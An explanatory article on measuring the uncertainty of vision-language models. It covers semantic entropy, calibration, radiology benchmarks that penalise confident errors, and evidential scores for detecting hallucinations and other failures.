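# Measuring the uncertainty of vision-language models on image questions as a safety check

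## What it means for a vision-language model to be uncertain

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and answers in text. For example, someone might photograph a medicine box and ask what dose the label gives. Researchers call this task visual question answering (VQA) and refer to the models as VLMs, LVLMs or multimodal LLMs. A wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, so it is hard to tell from the wording whether to rely on it. An uncertainty score is a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system can use the score to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person.

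How far any such number deserves trust depends on how the model arrives at an answer in the first place.

### From image to answer

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector converts those lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the text tokens (words or pieces of words) that the language model handles.

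Converting an image into visual tokens loses detail. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of roughly 56 × 56 pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a milder compression, in which a small network merges four neighbouring features into one token, compared with sixteen in Gemma 3, and larger images yield more tokens.

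The visual tokens and the question's tokens then enter the language model together. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the open model LLaVA and used this product as the training objective.

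The image only shifts the probabilities of words, and no step in the procedure checks the finished sentence against the picture. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, a plausible statement that the image or the facts do not support. *Visual Instruction Tuning* reports an example from LLaVA. A photograph showed a fridge containing yogurt and strawberries, but no strawberry-flavoured yogurt. When asked whether the fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA answered yes.

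### Why the same question gets different answers

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, use a photograph of a bag for which a model answers "pouch". Suppose, with scores invented for the purpose, that the language model gives "pouch" a score of 2, "bag" 1.5 and "pocket" 0.5, that every other word scores too low to matter, and that each word is a single token. The probability of word *i* is then

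$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *z* is the score and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The same three scores give quite different odds at different temperatures:

| Temperature | "pouch" | "bag" | "pocket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

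At temperature 1 the program draws from the model's own distribution. Ten runs would give "pouch" five or six times, "bag" about three times and "pocket" once, even with the same image, question and model. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely word takes nearly all the probability, and *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that in practice a setting of 0 means always taking that word ("greedy" decoding). The amount of disagreement among repeated answers therefore depends on both the model and the chosen temperature, so two studies that sample at different temperatures do not measure quite the same thing.

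Ordinary users rarely see this spread. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that most vision-language models default to a low temperature or to greedy decoding, which suits questions that need a precise answer. In its test of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, accuracy began to fall at higher temperatures. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement therefore requires extra answers. For *VLM-UQBench*, a benchmark for uncertainty methods, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each model once at temperature 0 and sampled ten more answers per question at 0.7.

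A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Computers round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many requests they handle together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) documents the effect in text-only models running at the common 16-bit precision BF16. In two runs on the same question, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the second, and the two answers diverged from that word on. The effect nearly vanished at 32-bit precision. The differences were largest in models that write long chains of reasoning, where a single early change of word changes everything after it, so a two-word answer about a photograph is probably less affected.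 If the answer does change at temperature 0, that shows at most that two words were nearly tied.

### Uncertainty in the input and uncertainty in the model

A model may spread its probability over several answers for two different reasons. *FUSE* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty from ambiguity or noise in the input, and epistemic uncertainty as variability in the predictions for a fixed input that comes from weak knowledge or unfamiliar data. It proposes a score that combines the two.

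Aleatoric uncertainty is common in VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and the questions they wanted answered. Some of the photographs are so blurred or badly lit that nobody could read the label in them. Ambiguous questions also cause aleatoric uncertainty. If a red mug and a blue mug are on the table, "What colour is the mug?" could refer to either, and more knowledge would not reveal which one the person meant.

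A test photograph in *Visual Instruction Tuning* gives an example of epistemic uncertainty. It shows a bowl of ramen in a clear close-up, paired with a question about the restaurant's name. According to the paper, answering requires wide knowledge and the ability to handle several languages. The picture is fine, but a model that lacks these abilities will be unsure or wrong where a better-trained one need not be.

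The distinction is harder to apply to another question about the fridge photograph, which asked for the brand of the yogurt. The paper notes that answering correctly requires processing the image at high resolution. If a model shrinks the image until the brand name is lost, the uncertainty can be blamed on the model, because a person who zooms in on the photograph can read the name. But the language model receives only the visual tokens, so the input it gets is ambiguous. Both descriptions seem correct, and the definitions give no basis for choosing between them.

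A second difficulty is with the usual definitions, which call uncertainty epistemic if more information would reduce it and aleatoric if it would not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argued in a 2025 position paper, which Wang and colleagues take up, that this division becomes unstable once a system can act. For example, the uncertainty from a blurred label is irreducible if a program must answer from one photograph, but reducible if it may ask for another.

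Then there is the matter of measurement. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, separates the two with a formula:

Entropy = Epistemic Entropy + P(correct) × Aleatoric Entropy

Entropy here measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers, and is 0 when a single answer has all of it. Suppose a cup and a book lie on a table, the question is "What is on the table?", and a model gives "cup" and "book" 40% each and "phone" 20%. The total entropy is 1.055 (using natural logarithms). Counting the two correct answers as one outcome leaves an 80/20 split, whose entropy of 0.500 is the epistemic part. The remaining 0.555 is 80% of 0.693, the entropy of the even split between "cup" and "book". This calculation requires knowing which answers are correct. The study uses ground-truth labels for its analysis but states that they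 are unavailable when uncertainty has to be estimated in practice, which is the only situation where a safety check is useful.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying uncertainty by its source: the image, the question, or the fit between them. This is useful in practice because the source suggests a remedy, such as retaking a bad photograph or rewording a vague question. The classification still relies on the judgement of three annotators, who picked 150 VizWiz examples for each category, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective.

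Most scores in use do not attempt this separation and return a single number. A high score can therefore mean that the answer is probably wrong, or that the question had several good answers. In the case of the two mugs, a high score is appropriate even though "red" would not be false.

### Good ranking, bad probabilities

An uncertainty score can be judged in two ways. One is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

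Papers use AUROC to measure how well a score separates different pairs of groups, so the meaning of a given figure depends on the pair. Wang and colleagues report that semantic entropy (a measure of disagreement among sampled answers) separates visually flawed photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on Qwen-VL and 0.56 on GPT-4o-mini. A model may read a blurred sign correctly or misread a sharp one, so a score that detects flawed photographs well does not necessarily detect wrong answers well.

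A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration for several models, now old, on multiple-choice image questions from the MMBench test, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA was right 74.1% of the time with an average confidence of 75.7%. The 13-billion version had the same accuracy but an average confidence of 83.6%, so it was overconfident. Before its final stage of training, the larger model was underconfident, with 63.6% accuracy and 42.3% confidence.

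A model's average confidence can be close to its average accuracy even when the model is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 0.075, several times the difference between its average confidence and average accuracy.

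A score can rank answers well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose five answers are right with a confidence of 95%, and five are wrong with a confidence of 90%. If the uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1, but the calibration is poor because none of the answers with 90% confidence are right. If instead every one of the 7-billion-parameter model's MMBench answers is given a confidence of 74.1%, the model's accuracy, the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ranking matters for withholding the worst answers, while calibration matters for someone who reads "90% sure" on a screen and acts on it.

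Neither property follows from consistency. If the score of "pouch" in the earlier example rises from 2 to 8, with "bag" at 2 and "pocket" at 1, then "pouch" has a probability of 99.7% at temperature 1. Ten runs will all return "pouch" about 97% of the time, even though the object is still a bag. Resampling shows how concentrated the model's distribution is, but the distribution can be concentrated on a wrong answer.

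Ta and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They collected questions about visually ambiguous images that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, so a good uncertainty score should have been high for all of them. They then divided the questions by how sharply the model's internal representation of the image pointed to particular words. Semantic entropy was high only where that representation was diffuse. Where it was sharp, the sampled answers hardly varied and the score stayed low. A check based on disagreement between sampled answers would miss these confident errors. The images came from a set designed to mislead, so the result shows that the failure occurs, but not how often it occurs with everyday photographs.

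### How the methods reached images

Modern work on uncertainty began with image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and so give a natural measure of confidence, the probability of the chosen label. In 2017 Guo and colleagues examined how well this confidence matched accuracy in deep networks, and Kendall and Gal separated uncertainty about the model from uncertainty in the data. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the probability of one answer is split between phrasings such as "a bag" and "it's a bag". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for text models in 2023. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues brought it to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024 as a detector of hallucinations. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls it highly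 competitive in that role but computationally demanding, since each score requires many generated answers. Chen and colleagues applied semantic entropy to open questions about pictures of living things and found that noisier pictures tended to give higher entropy, while adding sentences of description lowered it. In 2026 Wang and colleagues compared nine uncertainty scores on four vision-language models, and no score was best on all four.

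## Deciding which errors an uncertainty estimate must catch

No score is best on every model, so the choice depends on what will happen to an answer whose uncertainty score is high. A system can withhold the answer, refer the case to an expert, or ask the user for a better image or a clearer question. Its operators can also track the scores over weeks to see whether something has changed. A score that works well for one of these uses may be of little help for another.

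### What the score has to do

Withholding uncertain answers mainly requires scores that rank the answers well. Suppose a phone app reads medicine labels to blind people and withholds the 10% of answers with the highest uncertainty scores. Doubling every score would withhold the same answers, so the scores need not be probabilities. The main danger is a wrong dose with a low score, because a user who cannot see the label has no easy way to notice the mistake. But if the app reads only half the labels, its coverage (the share of questions it still answers) is 50%, and the user must find someone who can see to read the rest.

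Referral also needs only a ranking if the expert's time is fixed. A radiologist who can re-read twenty scans a day takes the twenty with the highest uncertainty scores. If the number of reviews isn't fixed, deciding which cases to refer requires a probability of error, to weigh the harm of an error against the effort of a review. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which scores models on when they escalate a patient's case, sets a penalty of 7 for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious one for the wrong serious reason. A model that escalated everyone and always named the right danger would score 42.7. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 73.5, though its lead over several others is within the margin of error.

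Errors of the same kind can also do very different amounts of harm. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses 200 radiology questions for which a radiologist marked whether each answer option was high-risk, unsafe or contradictory, separately from whether it was correct. An uncertainty score doesn't include this information, so a 20% chance of error gets the same score for a broken toe as for a collapsed lung, although the radiologist should see the lung case first.

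Referral also assumes that the expert will do better than the model, which is less certain if the expert sees the model's answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging by Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital. Well-argued rationales from a language model led readers to accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely too much on incorrect advice. Song's team thought expertise might protect against this. A cautious design might show the radiologist the scan before the model's answer.

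A single uncertainty score does not show whether the system should ask for a better image or a clearer question, because that depends on the cause of the uncertainty. If the system makes the wrong request, a blind user may keep retaking a photo that was already sharp. Neither request helps when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so the app should then tell the user it cannot answer and stop asking for more input.

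Monitoring depends on the level of the uncertainty scores. If every score rose by the same amount overnight, their ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, even though the camera, the patients or the model had clearly changed. A score therefore has to mean the same thing from month to month. Even then, a rise in uncertainty may show only that the inputs have become unusual. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, gives an example. The developers showed the model Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand with a question outside its normal domain. The model's confidence fell to 0.76, from at least 0.80 on ordinary clinical cases, but its answer was correct. That drop would help someone monitoring for unfamiliar images, but a rule that withheld every answer below 0.78 would have withheld a correct one. The developers chose this single image, so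 it provides little evidence of how often confidence drops on unfamiliar images or how often such a rule would withhold correct answers.

Driving and robotics also limit the time available. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed the open model InternVL2.5 on data-centre processors in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*. One answer took about 0.1 seconds, while scores based on ten sampled answers took about 0.9. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 metres during the single answer and 12.5 metres during the ten-answer scoring. A robot arm can stop while the system checks whether to trust an answer, but a car on a motorway needs a safe fallback such as slowing down, and braking for a false alarm is itself dangerous. On the road, the system can rarely ask a person to rephrase the question. For both robot arms and cars, the score must rank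 answers well when the system has to decide.

### A radiology test that penalises confident errors

Most tests of image models count only right answers, so a guess never scores lower than no answer. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India scored the first version of its benchmark this way. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared leading models with human experts on 50 difficult CT, MRI and X-ray cases. Expert radiologists reached 83% accuracy, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

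In one of those cases, the patient had acute appendicitis, but GPT-5 settled on small-bowel intussusception. Its written reasoning had moved between two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, and then to Crohn disease before it reached that answer. A radiologist reading the reasoning could have seen these shifts, but the accuracy score records one wrong answer, just as it would if the model had considered no other diagnosis.

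RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, takes that difference into account. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence in every answer from 0 to 4, and could say "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses a matching number, and "I don't know" scores zero. (How researchers elicit and train such stated confidence is a subject of its own.)

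The maximum was 2,000 points, or 10 per case if all cases count equally. Suppose a model gets 120 of the 200 cases right and always reports full confidence. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, leaving 400. If it instead answers "I don't know" on 40 of the cases it would have got wrong, it loses only 400 and ends with 800, doubling its score with the same number of correct diagnoses.

The human experts scored 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Two other measures had different leaders:

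| Measure | What it rewards | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted index | Correct answers, with a penalty for confident errors | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy index | Correct answers only | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover index | Reliable answers given alone, the share of cases answered alone, and successful handover of uncertain ones | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists. Confident errors probably explain much of the remaining gap in points, since the lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. The problem was worst in open-weight models and models built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence. Accuracy and training on medical images are therefore poor criteria for a hospital choosing a model to sort cases for its radiologists.

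It is less clear how well the points measure calibration. Suppose the middle confidence levels also gain and lose equal amounts, say 5 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point at the middle level, and 2 points at full confidence. To maximize its score, a model should then claim full confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and say "I don't know" whenever it is below. A rule that rewards an honest "60%" has to make the penalty grow faster than the reward as confidence rises. The Decoder describes the points only for high confidence and for "I don't know", so RadLE 2.0 may avoid this problem. If it does not, its main index tests whether a model can tell if its chance of being right is above 50%, which is useful for withholding answers but doesn't show that the model can give a trustworthy probability.

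For now, these results come from a press account. The lab has announced a full scientific paper with a cost analysis and a taxonomy of errors. It also plans to keep adding models, so the leaders may change.

A model may not abstain even when given the option. Huang and colleagues added "None of the above" to multiple-choice image questions, and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 0.27% of the time while InternVL2.5 never did. When explicitly told to choose it if unsure, both still did so less than 5% of the time, though they were wrong on roughly three questions in ten. Systems that need to withhold some of such models' answers will have to get the uncertainty score some other way.

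### Whether uncertainty can flag more than wrong answers

Huang and colleagues looked for one inside the model, and they wanted it to catch more than ordinary mistakes. They use "misbehaviour" for any output that departs from what people expect of the model, and test four kinds:

- hallucinations, such as reporting an object or a relation between objects that is not in the image;
- jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get round the model's safety training;
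- failures on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the model;
- failures on out-of-distribution images, whose style or quality differs from what the model learned on.

They attribute all four to epistemic uncertainty, which they divide into conflict (evidence that points in opposite directions) and ignorance (a lack of evidence). An ordinary probability doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who gives a light bulb a 50% chance of being on may have strong evidence on each side or none at all. Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability from the 1960s and 1970s, separates them by letting an observer leave some belief uncommitted.

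In the paper's example, one observer puts 0.6 of her belief on "on" and 0.2 on "off", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. A second puts 0.1 on "on" and 0.8 on "off", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Their conflict is the sum of the products of their beliefs in incompatible states, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. A third observer puts 0.3 on "on" and 0.2 on "off", and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. His conflict with the first is only 0.18, but his ignorance, which is the belief he leaves uncommitted, is the highest of the three.

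To get such numbers from a vision-language model, Huang and colleagues use its output layer, which turns a long list of internal values into scores for the next token. They convert the contribution of each internal value to each output into an evidence weight, keeping the weights as small as the layer's own parameters allow. Positive weights count in favour of an output and negative ones count against it. Adding them up gives every output *j* a total for support, $e_j^+$, and a total for opposition, $e_j^-$. Conflict (CF) and ignorance (IG) are then

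$$\mathrm{CF}=\sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-,\qquad \mathrm{IG}=\sum_j \exp(-e_j^-)$$

with

$$\eta_j^+=\frac{\exp(e_j^+)-1}{\sum_l \exp(e_l^+)-J+1},\qquad \eta_j^-=1-\frac{\exp(-e_j^-)}{1-\prod_l\left(1-\exp(-e_l^-)\right)}$$

where *J* is the number of outputs. The two η terms measure how strongly the evidence supports and opposes an output, so conflict is large when both are large for the same one.

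Suppose there are only two outputs, with support of 2 and 0.5. If the opposition is 1.5 against the well-supported output and 0.2 against the other, conflict is 0.59. Swapping the two opposition values lowers conflict to 0.10, because support and opposition now favor the same output. Ignorance is 1.04 in both cases. If the opposition drops to 0.1 against each output, ignorance rises to 1.81. The formula for ignorance doesn't include support, so it measures only the lack of evidence against the outputs, which is narrower than the name suggests.

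The method averages these values over all the tokens of an answer. It needs no extra training or repeated answers, and on InternVL2.5 it added less than 0.005 seconds, which is fast enough for the moving car. But it needs the model's internal values, which companies do not normally provide when they sell a model only through an online interface. A hospital therefore could not compute it for Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

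Huang and colleagues compared the two scores with five other methods on four open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The other methods were two based on ten sampled answers, two based on token probabilities, and HiddenDetect, a jailbreak detector that looks for signs of refusal inside the model. Averaged over everything, conflict reached an AUROC of 0.812 and ignorance 0.783, while the best rival, HiddenDetect, reached 0.707. The averages for each kind of misbehaviour are much less even:

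| Misbehaviour | Semantic entropy | Best of the five other methods | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.629 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.657 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.665 |
| Adversarial images | 0.636 | 0.717 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 0.561 | 0.694 | 0.894 | 0.948 |

For hallucinations and jailbreaks, the advantage over the best competing method is tiny. Nearly all of the gain comes from adversarial and out-of-distribution images, where the design of the questions could have inflated it. The model had to say whether an adversarial image showed its true label, or whether an out-of-distribution image matched its true caption, so the right answer was always "yes" and a wrong answer was "no". A score that was simply higher when the model answered "no" would seem to detect errors very well, even if it had nothing to do with the image.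 That might be why ignorance reached 0.999 in both groups on one of the models. Adding an equal number of questions whose right answer is "no" would show whether it was.

The jailbreak group's name is also somewhat misleading. Of its 2,800 items, 1,800 are photographs with a wrong label written on them, and the model has to choose between the true label and the wrong one. A model that chooses wrongly has misnamed an object but hasn't produced anything harmful.

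How well conflict detects hallucinations depends on what the question is about. On Qwen2.5-VL, conflict had an AUROC of 0.908 for questions about whether an object was present, but 0.501, no better than guessing, for questions about relations between objects. The other three models showed the same gap, with relation scores between 0.518 and 0.672. A robot needs both kinds of answer, such as whether there is a cup and whether it is on the shelf or in someone's hand.

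In the jailbreak results for Qwen2.5-VL, conflict scored 0.920 on open-ended prompts and 0.997 on yes-or-no prompts, but 0.535 on all jailbreaks together. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The cause may be that conflict values are generally higher for one format, so that correct answers in that format look more uncertain than wrong answers in the other. If so, a deployed system would need a separate threshold for each format, and monitoring would be even harder because a change in the mix of questions would look like a change in the model.

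Huang and colleagues conclude that conflict is the better sign of hallucinations and ignorance the better sign of out-of-distribution failures, a distinction that could help a system decide when to ask for a better image. Their average results support this, but on InternVL2.5 ignorance detected hallucinations better than conflict did (0.768 against 0.611). On the much larger Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, conflict was slightly better even for out-of-distribution images (0.731 against 0.714). The overall lead over HiddenDetect also nearly disappeared on that model, with 0.737 for conflict and 0.728 for HiddenDetect. An app for blind users that asked for a new photograph whenever ignorance was high would therefore be relying on a pattern that does not hold on every model.

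### Correct answers that do harm

Even a perfect uncertainty score would miss some dangerous answers, because they are correct. If someone asks how to do something harmful with the objects in a photograph and the model gives accurate instructions, its uncertainty should be low. The same is true if a stalker sends a picture of a house and the model correctly names the street. Stopping these answers requires checking the request or the content of the reply.

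The jailbreak results don't necessarily contradict this, although conflict did pick out some of the failures. For the open-ended prompts, Huang and colleagues used a classifier of harmful content to decide which responses counted as wrong. An uncertainty score can help there only if producing a harmful answer creates detectable conflict in the model, perhaps because its safety training favors refusing. A model without that training might comply with no conflict.

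Harm can also come from what an answer leaves out. A blind person asks whether the box in the picture is paracetamol, and the model correctly answers yes, but the tablets expired two years ago. A driver-assistance system uses the model to check whether the traffic light is green, and the model correctly answers yes, but a cyclist is still crossing. In both cases high confidence in the answer is justified, but the question didn't cover the hazard.

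## Sampling several answers and measuring their disagreement

Many wrong answers change when someone asks the question again, so an uncertainty score can detect them by measuring how much repeated answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a language model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Repeated sampling will not expose errors that a model makes every time, such as a misconception learned in training or a confident misreading of an ambiguous picture, and no uncertainty score will catch a correct answer that does harm.

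### The procedure

The basic method needs only the text that a model returns, so it works with models that companies sell through an online interface. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used it on radiology images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, at a cost of about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o. Their steps are typical:

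1. Ask the question once at a low temperature (they used 0.1) and keep this answer as the main one.
2. Ask the same question about the same image *k* more times at a raised temperature, each time from a fresh start. They collected 15 answers at temperature 1.0.
3. Sort these answers into groups with the same meaning.
4. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

The test for "same meaning" comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023). Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either one is true, the other must be too. The checker must be given the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

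### From groups to a score

Suppose a model gives 15 answers about the main finding on a chest X-ray. Nine mean pneumonia, four mean fluid around the lung and two mean a collapsed lung. The simplest score, sample consistency, is one minus the share of the largest group. With $n_i$ answers in group *i* and *k* answers in all, it is

$$U = 1-\frac{\max_i n_i}{k} = 1-\frac{9}{15} = 0.40$$

This score ignores how the other six answers divide. It would still be 0.40 if all six meant fluid around the lung, or if they named six different diseases. Discrete semantic entropy takes every group into account:

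$$\mathrm{DSE} = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{k}\,\log\frac{n_i}{k}$$

Wienholt and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so the pneumonia group contributes 0.133, the fluid group 0.153 and the collapsed-lung group 0.117, for a total of about 0.40. The maximum for 15 answers is log 15, or about 1.18, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning.

| Sizes of the groups | Sample consistency | DSE, base 10 | DSE, natural logarithm |
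|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13, 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 9, 6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 9, 4, 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 9 and six single answers | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 15 single answers | 0.93 | 1.18 | 2.71 |

An entropy of 0.40 is hard to interpret without the base of the logarithm. It is the base-10 entropy of 15 answers in groups of 9, 4 and 2, but in natural logarithms it is close to the value for a 13–2 split, which is a much milder disagreement. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by log *k*, where *k* is the number of sampled answers. This cancels the base and puts every score between 0 and 1. The groups of 9, 4 and 2 then score 0.34. However, the normalised score also depends on the sample size. Splits of 9–1 and 18–2 have the same entropy, but their normalised scores are 0.14 and 0.11.

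Both formulas score the whole set of samples and leave out the low-temperature answer. If that answer was "fluid around the lung", only four of the 15 samples support it, but sample consistency is still 0.40. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a test framework for medical image questions, includes a score for the share of samples whose meaning differs from the low-temperature answer, which here is 11/15, or 0.73. This score seems better for deciding whether to show that particular answer, but in the paper's tests it usually did slightly worse than semantic entropy.

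When the model's token probabilities are available, they can replace the counts. The probability of a group *C* is the total probability of the different answers in it, divided by the total for all the groups:

$$P(C) = \frac{\sum_{s\in C} p(s)}{\sum_{C'}\sum_{s\in C'} p(s)},\qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

where *p(s)* is the probability of answer *s* given the image and question. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94 in natural logarithms. Grouping the two ways of saying Paris lowers it to 0.33.

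Not all papers compute semantic entropy this way. For their experiments, Kuhn and colleagues estimated it by averaging −log *P(C)* over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.20 in the Paris example. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as above, but first average each answer's log-probability over its tokens so that long answers are not penalised, a step that they say has little theoretical justification. Gautam and colleagues pass the group totals through a further exponential, which lets the largest group dominate. For groups of 9, 4 and 2 equally probable answers, their formula gives about 0.05 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.93 for the discrete version. A threshold from one paper can therefore be useless with another paper's code, even when both use the same logarithm base.

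The probabilities seem to add little useful information. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well on text questions. The number of groups alone is also informative. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question from a text model, and the answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

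### How many answers to sample

Every extra answer costs another run of the model. Gautam and colleagues measured the benefit with Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) on 451 questions about radiology images. The table gives the AUROC of their version of semantic entropy when an entailment classifier did the grouping:

| Form of answer | 1 sample | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
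| Shortest possible label | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One sentence | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With only one answer, there is no disagreement to measure, so the score is no better than guessing. Most of the gain comes by the tenth answer, and Gautam and colleagues recommend 10 to 15. They treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise, so the gain from 15 to 20 answers may not be real. For text questions, Farquhar and colleagues chose ten answers, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough.

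These averages don't show how easily a small sample can miss a model's uncertainty on a single question. If a model gives its top answer 90% of the time, the chance that ten samples all agree on it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance falls to 21% with 15 samples and 12% with 20. A 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer requires 29 samples. A score of zero can therefore come from a model that is nearly certain or from one that would give a different answer one time in ten. All questions with a score of zero are also tied, so the score gives a system no basis for choosing which of those answers to withhold. Weighting by probability does not break the tie, because when all the samples fall into one group, that group always has a probability of 1.

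Small samples also tend to understate entropy because they are likely to miss rare answers. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, mean semantic entropy rose from 0.68 with 5 answers per prompt to 0.71 with 10 and 0.73 with 20. Eight of the ten cases ranked highest with 10 answers were also in the top ten with 5 answers, and all ten were with 20.

### Which temperature to use

Answers sampled at too low a temperature show almost no disagreement, while too high a temperature makes them disagree even on easy questions. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC on trivia questions at 0.5, where the answers were varied and reasonably accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and did not find the method very sensitive to such settings. They also barred the model from choosing very unlikely tokens, which may have prevented the worst effects of the higher temperature.

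In *VISTA*, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled mean semantic entropy, from 0.42 to 0.89. At least eight of the ten highest-ranked cases stayed the same at every setting. The audit flags cases with a separate score, which goes down as the answers become more varied, and the number of cases above its fixed cut-off fell from 168 to 118. Someone who only needs a ranking can therefore choose the temperature somewhat freely, but using a threshold requires fixing the temperature first and resetting the threshold if the temperature changes.

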